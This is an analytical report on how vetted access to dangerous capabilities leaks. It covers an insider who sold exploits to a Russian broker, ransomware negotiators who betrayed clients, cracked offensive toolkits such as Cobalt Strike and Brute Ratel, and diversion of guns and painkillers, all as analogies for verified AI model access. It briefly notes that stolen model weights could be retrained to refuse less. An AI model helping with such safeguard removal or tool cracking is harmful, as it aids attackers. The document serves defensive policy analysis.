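He made his first known sale in April 2022, about six years after he joined. Using the name John Taylor, he contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises for exploits, and agreed to sell one for $240,000. He sold eight exploits or components in all, under contracts worth more than $4 million, but collected only about $1.3 million. Some contracts also paid him to keep the tools working when software makers released fixes.

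Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which stopped outsiders, but Williams copied the files to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) reports that he then removed anything that identified him or Trenchant. He also had "super user" access, which let him see all activity and logs on the network.

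In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that the broker was selling a component of one of its products, and opened an inquiry. Williams supervised the person running the inquiry. It found no break-in, only that a former employee had connected a device to the internet that was supposed to stay offline.

Four months later, Williams told a developer on a video call that Trenchant was suspending him, and the company later dismissed the developer. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it and said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome exploits. Lawfare reported that he called himself a scapegoat.

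Williams kept selling even after he recognised some of his code in the hands of a South Korean broker. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for an exploit, which he delivered days before an FBI interview on 2 July. He told the agents that the thief was most likely an insider who had copied the files to a phone or external drive. On 6 August they showed him his own contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

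The theft went undetected for about 30 months after the first sale, until the FBI warned the company. By then the stolen code had reached the market. Identifying Williams took another ten months, during which he sold at least one more exploit.

### What the government recovered from Williams

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, his house and a collection of watches and jewellery, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

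The same announcement puts Trenchant's loss at $35 million, which matches an estimate Williams gave the FBI for just two of the tools. The judge closed part of the hearing so that the company and the intelligence agencies could discuss the harm, and their statements remain sealed.

Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could have sold to any customer without government permission. If so, the company's sales policy was the main thing keeping them from Russia, much as an AI company's terms keep a vetted user from passing on an exploit. Williams could not control what the buyer did with the tools, though his lawyer said he had chosen the ones least likely to cause harm.

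On the day Williams was sentenced, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner. According to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the Treasury said the firm had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Sanctions can block the broker's money but cannot retrieve the files. Williams's arrest probably did more to limit the damage, because it ended the updates to the tools. Without updates, each exploit stops working on devices whose makers have fixed the flaw.

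Some of the stolen code may have spread much further. In 2025 Google's researchers found a kit called Coruna, which contained 23 iPhone exploits. Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) describes how a surveillance company's customer used the kit in February, suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainian websites in July, and it was used through fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites in December. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026).

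Nobody has shown publicly that Williams sold any part of Coruna, and Google could not determine how the kit spread. The kit attacks iPhone software released up to December 2023, which is consistent with a sale by Williams but also with a leak from a government customer.

Coruna shows how long such tools can stay in use after a leak. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, November 2026) described an advertising operation that attacked iPhones with kits from two families, one of them Coruna's. Since May, Roshan and Stein had linked the operation to more than 480 advertising domains, aimed at people in over 47 countries. iPhones with current software are safe from Coruna, so the number of vulnerable phones falls only as fast as people update them.

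### Negotiators on both sides

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies hit by it often hire incident responders to contain the attack and negotiators to bargain over the ransom. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were negotiators at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at another security company, Sygnia.

In 2023 the three men carried out their own ransomware attacks. They used BlackCat, a criminal service that supplied the software and an extortion website in return for 20% of each ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They attacked five companies, but only one, a medical firm, paid, and it paid about $1.2 million. After BlackCat's cut, each man's share was about $320,000. They also caused the leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

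Martino's second scheme depended on his job. While he negotiated for five DigitalMint clients, he told BlackCat's side how much they were willing to pay and what their insurance covered. One hospitality company offered $1 million in a chat, but Martino had advised his accomplice to keep refusing, and the company eventually paid almost $16.5 million. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that the five clients paid $75.3 million altogether, about 60 times what the men got from their own attacks. Some of the clients would have paid a ransom anyway, so his betrayal cost them less than that total.

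A verified AI account might have helped with the attacks, which took technical skill, but not with betraying the client, which took only the client's trust. Vetting people by profession means relying on them not to abuse either their skills or their clients' trust.

In April 2025, two years after the attacks began, the Justice Department told DigitalMint that it was investigating Martino. DigitalMint says it immediately dismissed him and cut off his access. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* reports that both employers say they dismissed the men when they learned of the federal investigation. As at Trenchant, the employers learned of the crimes from the government.

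A grand jury indicted the men in October 2025. Çelebi's *DOJ indicts DigitalMint and Sygnia employees for orchestrating ransomware attacks* (2025) did not name Martino, referring to him only as a former DigitalMint employee. Goldberg tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. He and Martin pleaded guilty in December and were each sentenced to four years in April 2026. Martino pleaded guilty that month and was sentenced to 70 months in July.

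Investigators seized $10 million in assets from Martino, about 13% of what his five clients paid. The FBI had done more for victims in December 2023, before any of the three faced charges, by disrupting BlackCat itself. It seized several of the group's websites and gave victims a decryption tool, which the Justice Department says saved them about $99 million. The FBI could hit many BlackCat affiliates at once because they relied on a shared service, but it had no such option with the exploits that Williams sold as files.

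### North Korean workers in American jobs

Other people get inside a vetted company by applying for a job under a false identity. North Korea has placed thousands of programmers and technicians in remote jobs abroad this way, mainly to earn money for the government. An American accomplice often keeps the worker's company laptop at home, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees a connection from an American address.

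In July 2025 a judge sentenced one such host, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to deceive 309 US businesses and earned more than $17 million. In November 2025 the department announced guilty pleas in related cases that affected more than 136 American companies. Two defendants had taken employers' drug tests on behalf of workers overseas.

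These figures count deceived employers, and the department reported no case in which a worker used an employer's verified AI access. But a worker hired this way could get that access without deceiving the AI company. If the worker joined the security team of an approved firm, the firm's own administrator could assign them the exemption in good faith.

The provider's usual technical checks would not help much. The worker's requests would come from the company's own laptop, so they would pass a check for approved internet addresses. Company sign-on rules would tie the requests to an employee, but to the wrong person. A selfie check for each user would work better, although the drug tests show that some accomplices will turn up in person.

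A provider that checked every individual could also notice if one American appeared on the security teams of four unrelated customers, which a single employer could not see. Some honest consultants would match this pattern too, so it would be a reason to look closer, not to cancel the access.

### What each check had established

| Person | What the earlier checks could show | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
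| Williams | Years of work for an intelligence agency and a trusted company | He would start selling exploits in 2022 |
| Martino | A real career at several security companies | He was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him |
| Goldberg and Martin | Real jobs and real skills | How they used those skills in secret |
| North Korean worker | The name belonged to a real American | Who was doing the work |

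Better initial checks might have caught the false employee and perhaps Martino. But DigitalMint says it ran background checks, and Martino had previously worked for employers including the large contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. A background check mostly finds crimes that someone has already detected. Anthropic relies on a small firm's own statement about whether it checks its staff, but in this case even a truthful statement that it did would not have helped.

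Williams started stealing in 2022, so no check in 2016 could have caught him. Repeating the checks might not have helped either. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts, so a review of his finances might have shown only that he was rich and had expensive tastes. His family described burnout and money worries, while prosecutors blamed greed, but many honest managers would fit either description.

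The Trenchant inquiry also suggests a weakness in how AI companies handle warnings. A provider that notices something odd and writes to the customer's administrator may be writing to the person responsible. It should have a second contact at each firm, preferably one who does not use the exemption.

The provider has an advantage over Trenchant because it keeps the logs on its own servers, where no customer's super user can read or alter them. If police find a suspicious exploit, the provider could search the stored outputs for similar code and identify the account. It could not do this under a zero-data-retention agreement, and the search might miss code that the user had rewritten.

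### Estimating how many insiders misuse access

The cases give us a few known offenders but not the number of people with similar access who did nothing wrong, so we can't calculate a rate of misuse. Even with a good count, the estimated rate would have a wide range because serious cases are so rare.

If 200 people could have stolen Trenchant's exploits over three years, one known thief in 600 person-years of access gives a yearly rate of about 0.17% per person. The 200 is invented, but any rate estimated from a single case is very uncertain. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%. For a programme with 3,000 users, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be between 12% and near certainty, which is too wide a range to judge whether the programme is safe.

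The choice of company also biases the estimate, because Trenchant is in the calculation only since somebody there was caught. Adding ten similar firms with no known thefts would cut the rate to about 0.015%. Undetected thefts would raise it again. If investigators find only one thief in ten, the true rate is ten times the observed rate.

Slow detection hides more cases. If thefts usually take 30 months to detect, as Williams's did, a count from the past five years would miss nearly all those that began in the second half of that period. If thefts begin at a steady rate, doubling the count would correct for the delay, but not for thieves who are never caught.

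Detected cases also come in clusters. Martin and Martino worked for the same firm and committed crimes together, and one investigation in Arizona found 309 businesses that had been deceived. A sudden rise in the count may mean only that investigators found one accomplice connected to many cases.

An employer can learn very little from a clean record. When no misuse has occurred in *n* person-years, the upper end of a 95% interval for the yearly rate is roughly 3/*n*. A firm with 50 vetted testers and no known cases in three years has 150 person-years of data, so its yearly rate could still be as high as 2%. An AI company with 5,000 verified users and no known cases in one year could put the limit at 0.06%, but only if it would have noticed every case. If it would have noticed only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.12%.

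Providers could get a better figure by checking accounts at random, not only when they suspect something. If 300 randomly chosen users repeated their selfie checks and all of them passed, the provider could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of accounts were being used by someone other than the verified person. Random checks would catch lent logins and some false employees, but not someone like Williams, who would have passed because he was who he claimed to be.

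## Licensed hacking tools that escaped their vetted buyers

Williams stole exploits that Trenchant sold only to governments. Other companies vet private security firms and sell them whole attack toolkits, much like verified access to AI models. Buyers install these tools on their own machines, so the evidence is about copied programs, not AI accounts.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Security testers use Cobalt Strike, made by Fortra, to imitate what an intruder does after getting into a network. The tester first gets a small program called a Beacon onto one computer, for example through an email attachment. The Beacon connects to a server the tester controls, which lets the tester explore the network, copy files and install more software, all things that ransomware gangs also want to do.

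According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), Fortra vets the security professionals who buy licences for Cobalt Strike and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls. Criminals avoid the vetting by using cracked copies, usually older versions altered to run without a valid licence. The UK's National Crime Agency dates this piracy to the mid-2010s and says the guides and training videos that come with the legal version let criminals with little skill use the tool.

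By 2023 few criminals needed to pay for a copy of Cobalt Strike. Gallagher reports in *The Phantom Menace*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, that version 4.7 had circulated on file-sharing sites since autumn 2022. Some sellers charged $5,000 or more for Cobalt Strike as a service, but he thought only inexperienced attackers were likely to buy it.

Microsoft linked more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries to the ransomware families that used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The count covers all attacks linked to those families, so some may not have involved Cobalt Strike.

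### What the takedowns achieved

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share warnings about attacks, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. The three could then notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. Microsoft said it fully expected the criminals to try again.

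Police followed with Operation Morpheus in the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency led forces from seven countries against 690 malicious Cobalt Strike installations at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86%) were offline. The agency says this took more than two and a half years of work with other police forces and private companies.

Taking a server down cuts the criminals off from the computers they infected through it, but they still have the program on their own machines and can install the same copy on another rented server.

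The best-known result is an 80% fall over two years in the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild, which Fortra reported in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (March 2025). Fortra also reported that it and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time from detecting a malicious server to taking it down was under one week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of this speed to automated notices to hosting providers.

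Fortra made these measurements itself, doesn't explain how it counted copies, and has a commercial interest in the result. Even if the fall is real, criminals may be using Cobalt Strike as often as before. For example, if they set up 100 new servers a week and each stays up for five weeks, 500 are running at any moment. If each stays up for only one week, 100 are running, which is an 80% fall with no change in the number set up. Fortra has not published the earlier takedown time, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from faster takedowns.

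Takedown time is also measured only from when someone detects the server. A server that runs unnoticed for 30 days and is removed five days after detection counts as five days, not 35. If criminals have learned to hide their servers better, Fortra would see fewer copies and could still report fast takedowns.

Faster takedowns probably hurt slow attackers most. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intruder who kept intermittent access to one organisation's network for nearly two months. Weekly takedowns would have forced that intruder to replace a Cobalt Strike server about eight times. A gang that can deploy ransomware within a few days might finish before the first takedown.

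Attackers still use Cobalt Strike. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* describes a Cobalt Strike server that the company flagged in February 2026 and that was part of an attack with ransomware called The Gentlemen.

### Brute Ratel

Chetan Nayak, a former tester at two large security companies, began selling Brute Ratel in December 2020. It does much the same job as Cobalt Strike but is designed with more emphasis on evading security software. By July 2022 it had 350 customers with more than 480 licences, which cost $2,500 per user for the first year, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Abusing BRc4 Red Team* (2022).

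The screening was light. IT World Canada reported that buyers had to give and verify a business email address before Nayak issued a licence. Anyone who registers a company and a web domain can pass that check. Vitali Kremez, head of the security firm AdvIntel, said that former members of the ransomware gang Conti had passed it with fake American companies (SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*). Anthropic's evidence requirements for small firms would have made this slower but not impossible.

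Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the first well-known misuse of Brute Ratel in a file on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files and shares them with security companies. The file had been uploaded on 19 May 2022, about 17 months after sales began. Nayak said that a disgruntled employee of one of his customers had leaked the licence. He can tell which licence produced a Brute Ratel file, so he could identify this one and revoke it.

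Revocation worked only while the software still checked the licence. On 13 September 2022, someone uploaded a complete, valid copy of Brute Ratel 1.2.2 to VirusTotal. Nayak could disable that copy, but he said that a Russian-speaking group called Molecules had then removed the licence check. By 28 September, cracked copies that he couldn't disable were on several of the largest crime forums (BushidoToken's *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (2022)). Nobody knows who uploaded the original. Nayak blamed another security company, but BushidoToken says that accusation was disproven.

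These figures give a rough estimate of how often vetted buyers leak. If the number of customers grew steadily from zero to 350 over the 19 months to July 2022, their time as customers adds up to about 280 years. One known leak in that time gives a rate of about 0.36% per customer per year. At that rate, a programme with 200 organisations, about the size of Project Glasswing after June, would have a 51% chance of at least one leak in a year.

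Like the Trenchant estimate, this one rests on a single case, so its range is wide. The 95% interval for the yearly rate is about 0.01% to 2%, which puts the chance of at least one case a year among 200 organisations between 2% and 98%. The estimate leaves out the fake companies, which never had a rightful user, and any leak that Nayak didn't discover.

The cracked version did not replace Cobalt Strike, though many defenders had expected it to. Gallagher found fewer than 20 Brute Ratel detections among Sophos customers from September 2022 to March 2023, against thousands for Cobalt Strike. He suggests this was partly because Cobalt Strike was free and attackers already knew it, and partly because some posters on crime forums disliked Brute Ratel's interface. He adds that the upload had given every security company a copy to study, so the well-defended targets against which attackers might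 have wanted to use Brute Ratel quickly learned to block it.

The last reason depends on the leak being public. If the uploader had passed the copy privately to one gang, security companies would have had much less to study, and few of their products would have recognised the tool. A widely shared leak reaches more people but may be less useful to each of them.

### Shellter

Shellter wraps another program so that antivirus software fails to recognise it, but Shellter itself doesn't control infected computers. Testers use it to find out whether a client would notice an attack. The Shellter Project sells the full version, Shellter Elite, only to companies that pass its vetting, which it says had prevented any leak since February 2023.

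Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* made the leak public. Its researchers found that criminals were using Shellter Elite to hide infostealers. The wrapped files contain dates that help to reconstruct the sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April | The Shellter Project releases version 11.0 |
| 17 April | The leaked licence begins, if it ran for exactly one year |
| 27 April | Date inside the earliest malicious file that Elastic lists |
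| 16 May | A researcher posts a screenshot of the tool for sale on a crime forum |
| 18 June | Elastic notices suspicious activity |
| 2 July | Elastic publishes its findings |
| 4 July | The Shellter Project confirms the leak |

If the start date is right, the tool went from a vetted customer to an attack in ten days. The Shellter Project learned which customer was responsible about 66 days after the attack, and only because an outside company published a report and supplied samples. All five files that Elastic lists have the same licence expiry time, to the second, which suggests a single leaked copy supplied several criminal campaigns.

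Shellter's vendor says a customer that had recently bought licences leaked its copy of the tool, while SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* describes the copy as stolen from that customer. It is unclear from either account whether anyone at the customer's firm meant to pass it on.

The Shellter Project accused Elastic of knowing about the activity for several months and staying silent to get more publicity. The dates don't support this. Elastic told CSO Online, for *Discovery of compromised Shellter security tool raises disclosure debate*, that it obtained the April files in June, so it published about two weeks after noticing the activity. Robert Beggs, who runs a Canadian security firm and uses Shellter's products, also rejected the complaint, saying that Elastic's job is to detect tools like Shellter and that their makers should watch for misuse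 themselves.

Still, a private message in June would have taken Elastic little effort. The leaking customer was still in good standing and would have received the next version, which was better at avoiding detection, if the vendor hadn't delayed the release for unrelated personal reasons. The vendor called this "sheer luck". In the following days it issued an update only to vetted customers, excluding the leaker, as TechRadar's *This top security platform is being hacked to carry out malware threats* reports. On 10 July it said it would also strengthen its copy protection (The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025)).

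The vendor admitted that the update had no effect on the copy already in criminal hands (Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers abuse Shellter Elite after software leak, vendor confirms*). But Shellter writes the licence's expiry time into every file it wraps, and 28 of the program's functions check it before they run. Unless someone removed those checks, as Molecules did with Brute Ratel, files made with the leaked copy would have lost these functions on 17 April 2026, limiting the misuse to slightly less than a year without any action from the vendor.

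A third vendor, the maker of Nighthawk, another tool for imitating attackers, traced its leak without outside samples of this kind. According to *Nighthawk 0.3.4*, a hidden mark in the leaked copy led the vendor to the internal testing team of a large American financial company. The vendor disabled the team's access and ended its licences but never found out how the copy got out. A large financial company's security team would pass almost any vetting, so stricter checks on buyers would probably not have prevented this leak.

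### A copied program and a hosted model

The recovery in each case depended on what the outsiders held:

| What the outsider holds | What the provider can do | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| A login to a hosted model | Close the account | Whatever the user has saved |
| A program that still checks its licence | Revoke the licence or let it expire | The program, once someone removes the check |
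| A cracked program | Get its servers taken down, one by one | The program, on any new server |
| A stolen copy of a model's weights | Very little | The whole model, on any computer large enough to run it |

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so an outsider with a vetted user's login can use it without cracking any software. When the provider closes the account, the outsider loses access immediately, wherever they are. But exploits that the model has already written can still be used, like the ones Williams sold.

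The provider of a hosted model also sees every request, which a software vendor doesn't. Nayak and the Shellter Project learned of misuse when files turned up in other companies' collections. Hosting makes earlier detection possible, but someone still has to review the requests, as the two weeks of outside use of Mythos Preview suggest.

A leaked account is worse than a leaked program in one respect, because the outsider's access can improve over time. A cracked copy of Brute Ratel 1.2.2 gets older, and security companies learn to recognise it. But until the provider notices the leak, an account may receive each new model automatically, as Shellter's leaking customer nearly received the new version.

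The advantages of hosting disappear if someone steals the weights, the files of numbers that make up the model. The thief can then run the model without an account, logs or filters, and can retrain it to refuse less. Stolen weights might be harder to find than Cobalt Strike. Police and security companies can find Cobalt Strike servers because infected computers must connect to them over the internet. A stolen model can run on private computers that never connect to a victim's, so there may be no server to find. The thief needs expensive computers, which rules out many small criminals but not a government.

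Stolen weights also have no expiry date, and a provider could not easily add one. Shellter's expiry date works because the program itself checks it. Weights have to be loaded by a separate program, and the thief can choose one that doesn't check for a date.

### Whether attackers gave up or switched

Even if the 80% fall in Cobalt Strike copies is accurate, attacks may have fallen by much less. In the first quarter of 2023, Cobalt Strike made up about 20% of the attack tools that Sophos recognised by their signatures. If that share held elsewhere and misuse fell in line with the number of copies, total detections would have fallen by between 0% and 16%, depending on how many attackers switched to other tools.

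Attackers had plenty of alternatives to Cobalt Strike. Gallagher found that Sophos detected Meterpreter, Metasploit's remote-control program, far more often than Cobalt Strike. Detections of Sliver, a free toolkit for imitating attackers, had sometimes exceeded those of Cobalt Strike, including in the two months before he wrote. Both tools are open source, so anyone can download them and no vendor screens the users.

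His figures cover the period up to about the time of the court order, so they can't show that takedowns caused the switch. Better detection may have started the switch earlier. SANS, a security training organisation, said in 2022 that security products had focused so heavily on Cobalt Strike that it had become less useful to attackers, and that some attackers then set up fake firms to get Brute Ratel.

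Many attackers use more than one tool. The DFIR Report's *Nitrogen Campaign Drops Sliver and Ends With BlackCat Ransomware* (2024) describes intruders who, in November 2023, loaded both Sliver and Cobalt Strike onto the first computer they entered. The intruder in the two-month case used Brute Ratel, Cobalt Strike and a third piece of malware. Losing one tool would have inconvenienced these intruders, but they could have continued with another.

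The takedowns may still have reduced harm, because switching tools takes effort. An experienced gang can learn Sliver, but a beginner who depended on Cobalt Strike's manuals and videos might give up or make mistakes that defenders notice. Measuring this effect would require counting all intrusions the same way before and after the takedowns, and Fortra's figures cover only its own product.

An AI company that cancels a leaked verified account faces the same uncertainty. It can measure how much the account used its model and see that use stop, but it can't see whether the person has moved to another company's model or downloaded an open-weight one. The cancellation can reduce attacks only if those alternatives are noticeably worse.

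## How much leaks from controls on guns, prescription medicines and bank accounts

People who lose access to a gun, a prescription or a bank account can also look for substitutes, and researchers have studied controls on these for much longer than they have studied AI access. The figures come mostly from the United States and Britain, and none covers AI accounts.

### Two rates that are easy to confuse

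The diversion rate is the share of lawful holders who pass what they hold to someone who did not qualify for it. The supply share is the share of all misuse that depends on diverted goods. Suppose 1,000,000 people hold a licence, 0.5% of them divert once in a year, and each diversion leads to one case of misuse. If there are 10,000 cases of misuse that year, the 5,000 diversions account for half of them. Defenders and critics of the licence can then both cite accurate figures, because half of all misuse starts with a licence holder even though 99.5% of holders follow the rules.

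The supply share can change even if every holder behaves as before. If the police closed all the other sources and nobody switched to diverted supplies, misuse would halve to 5,000 cases, but the supply share would rise to 100%. If smugglers instead brought in enough for 100,000 cases, the supply share would fall to 5%, although the amount diverted would be unchanged.

The supply share also depends on how much misuse each diversion allows. It equals *N* × *d* × *k* / *M*, where *N* is the number of holders, *d* is the diversion rate, *k* is the number of cases of misuse per diversion and *M* is the total number of cases. In the example, *k* is one. For a bottle of pills, *k* cannot exceed the number of pills, but a login has no such limit. A programme with 5,000 verified users and a diversion rate of 0.5% has only 25 diverted logins, but if each served 40 people, the programme would have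 1,000 unintended users.

A provider can use the diversion rate to judge whether its checks and penalties keep holders from diverting their access. The supply share is an upper limit on how much misuse would fall if diversion ended. Misuse would actually fall by less, because some people would find another source.

### Guns bought for someone else

American law requires licensed gun dealers to check the buyer's background, but not that of the person who will end up with the gun. Someone who would fail the check can ask a girlfriend or a cousin to buy the gun, which is called a straw purchase. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) says people agree to this for money, under pressure from friends or partners, because of threats, or because they don't know it is illegal. A straw purchase can bring up to 15 years in prison, or 25 if someone later uses the gun in a felony,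 terrorism or drug trafficking.

For *Buying a handgun for someone else* (2003), Sorenson and Vittes had interviewers telephone 120 handgun dealers, six in each of 20 large cities, to test whether they would sell a gun meant for another person. The researchers randomly assigned each dealer a caller who wanted the gun for themselves, as a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend, or for a girlfriend or boyfriend who "needs it". Dealers were willing to sell in 87.5% of the calls about the caller's own gun, 70.8% of those about a gift, and 52.5% of those about a partner who "needs it", which the researchers treated as an illegal sale.

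The last figure is probably 21 dealers out of 40, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 37% to 67%. Dealers who said yes on the telephone might not have gone through with the sale, and some may have taken "needs it" to mean a gift. Because the result is old, I would not rely on it for how American dealers behave now.

The 87.5% may matter more than the 52.5%, because a real straw buyer would say the gun was for herself, not her boyfriend, and the dealer would have no reason to refuse. The experiment measures how dealers treat honest callers with a suspicious request. If a buyer lies, the background check still finds a clean record, just as a selfie check correctly approves a paid stand-in.

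### Where criminals' guns came from

The best evidence on where criminals get their guns comes from prisoners. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports the results of a 2016 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 24,848 inmates in 364 prisons. About 21% of prisoners had a gun with them during the crime that put them in prison. Of those who said where they got it, 43% got it on the street or from the underground market, 25% from a relative or friend, including as a gift, and 6% by theft. Another 7% found it at the scene of the crime.

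Only 7% of the prisoners had bought the gun in their own name from a licensed dealer. Most of those who went to a licensed dealer said the dealer had run a background check. The check worked as designed for them, because they had no disqualifying record and committed the crime later. A stricter rule on passing guns to others would not have affected this group.

The 43% describes only the last step. If a straw buyer sold a pistol to a street dealer who sold it to a robber, the robber would truthfully answer "the street". The survey therefore can't give a single figure for the share of guns that leaked from lawful sales. The share is 11% if we count only people who received the gun as a gift or had someone buy it for them, and about three-quarters if every gun from the street, a friend or a thief began with a lawful sale.

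The survey also has other weaknesses. About 30% of the selected prisoners did not take part, more than 10% of those who had carried a gun gave no usable answer about its source, and some prisoners may have lied about their crimes. The survey covers only people the police caught. It is also ten years old, so it has little information on the guns that people now assemble privately from parts.

### What gun tracing catches

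ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* draws on a survey of the agents who investigated gun trafficking. Its third volume covers 9,708 investigations that closed between 2017 and 2021, according to AmmoLand's *DOJ Report Rebukes Some Government Claims on Gun Trafficking* (2024). ATF found that unlicensed dealers, who buy guns mainly to resell them, accounted for 68,388 guns, or about 20 per investigation. That was 54% of all the trafficked guns, and straw purchases made up the second-largest share of cases, according to AP's *Federal Report Finds 68,000 Guns Were Illegally Trafficked Through Unlicensed Dealers*.

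These figures imply about 127,000 trafficked guns in five years, or 25,000 a year. *The Supply Side of Violence*, by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, estimates 1.27 million for the ten years to the end of 2026, or 127,000 a year. If both are right, investigators dealt with about a fifth of trafficked guns. But ATF's five-year total is almost exactly a tenth of Everytown's ten-year estimate, so Everytown may have scaled up ATF's count, in which case the two figures are not independent evidence.

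Americans own roughly 400 million guns. Even by Everytown's estimate, traffickers would divert only about 0.03% of them a year, yet diverted guns may make up as much as three-quarters of the criminal supply. One reason is that guns last for decades, so those on the street today were diverted over many years. Another is that criminals need few guns compared with the number in lawful hands.

Serial numbers reveal some of this diversion. When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it through the manufacturer and the dealer to the last known retail buyer. The time between that purchase and the recovery is called the time-to-crime. ATF treats a short time-to-crime as a sign of trafficking. Other signs are that the person found with the gun is not the buyer, or that the gun moved from a state with loose gun laws to one with strict laws. Suppose a woman buys six similar pistols in March,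 and by June police in another state have taken two of them from people she doesn't know. A burglary could explain one recovery, but two suggest a straw purchase.

Time-to-crime runs from a gun's sale until police find it, so it overstates how long the gun took to leak. A pistol that changed hands the day after the sale and turned up three years later has a time-to-crime of three years. The figures also leave out the most successful diversions, because guns that police never find have no time-to-crime.

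Investigators now rely more on this kind of evidence. ATF reports that referrals from Crime Gun Intelligence Centers, which analyse evidence from recovered guns, started 32.9% of the trafficking cases in 2021, up from 13.1% in 2017. But the evidence arrives late, because police usually recover a gun only after somebody has carried or used it illegally. Convicting the straw buyer stops her from buying more guns, but doesn't help police find the other four pistols unless she tells them where they went.

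### Painkillers from friends and relatives

A student with a prescription for attention-deficit medicine can give two tablets to a roommate before an exam and still have enough for the month. The roommate pays nothing, and both may think of it as a favour. People often share painkillers in the same way.

The US government asks people about this in its National Survey on Drug Use and Health. In 2013 and 2014 an average of 10.7 million people a year misused prescription painkillers, which includes taking more than the doctor ordered as well as taking someone else's. SAMHSA, the federal health agency that runs the survey, gives a detailed breakdown of where they got the pills:

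| Source, 2013–14 | Share |
|---|---|
| Free from a friend or relative | 50.5% |
| One doctor | 22.1% |
| Bought from a friend or relative | 11.0% |
| Bought from a dealer or stranger | 4.8% |
| Taken from a friend or relative without asking | 4.4% |
| More than one doctor | 3.1% |
| Other | 4.1% |

Friends and relatives supplied about 66% of the misusers, mostly for free, while dealers and strangers supplied fewer than one in 20. This suggests that a control aimed at sellers can miss the main route. The pattern is almost the opposite for Claude accounts, which spread mostly through sellers.

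The 2024 survey shows less sharing than in 2013–14. In 2024, 43.7% of painkiller misusers got the pills from a health-care source and 49.9% from a friend, relative, drug seller or stranger, according to Filter's *SAMHSA’s National Drug Use Survey Continues to Be Weird About Fentanyl*. In 2013–14, the figures were 25.2% and 70.7%. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns against combining the 2025 data with data from 2020 or earlier because the methods changed. The 2024 survey also came after that change, so part of the apparent fall in sharing may come from the new methods.

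People who misuse pills from their own doctor have not received diverted medicine, so diversion supplied at most about half of the misuse in 2024. To estimate the diversion rate, we also need to know how many people misuse painkillers compared with how many hold them lawfully. Han, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in the 2021 survey of 47,291 adults that 12.1% of those who had taken prescription opioids in the past year had misused them.

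Of every 100 adults who used a prescription opioid in a year, about 12 misused it. If half of those 12 got the drug from someone else, about 94 of the 100 had their own prescription. If each of the other six had a different supplier among the 94, roughly 6% of the lawful holders diverted some pills. If each supplier served two people, the rate would be about 3%.

This is a rough estimate from two surveys three years apart. Some sellers deal in stolen or counterfeit pills, which would lower the rate, and some misusers have several suppliers, which would raise it. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to 200 to match the rate for guns. People who give a pill away lose almost nothing, usually see no harm in it and are hardly ever punished.

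The survey also misses some of the people most likely to misuse drugs. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* points out that it leaves out people who live outside, in cars, or in jail or prison. They may depend more on dealers, in which case the survey overstates the role of friends.

### What prescription monitoring can see

American states keep databases of the controlled medicines that pharmacies dispense, and many require doctors to look up a patient before prescribing. This system, called prescription monitoring, is good at finding a patient who fills prescriptions from four doctors, because the database lists all four together.

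In the 2013–14 survey breakdown, patients with several doctors accounted for 3.1% of misusers, or about 330,000 people. More than 5 million misusers got their pills free from a friend or relative, who would appear in the monitoring database as a patient with one doctor, one pharmacy and a normal dose. Patients with several doctors may also have supplied some of those 5 million, so monitoring could reach more than 3.1% of misusers, but the survey does not show how many more.

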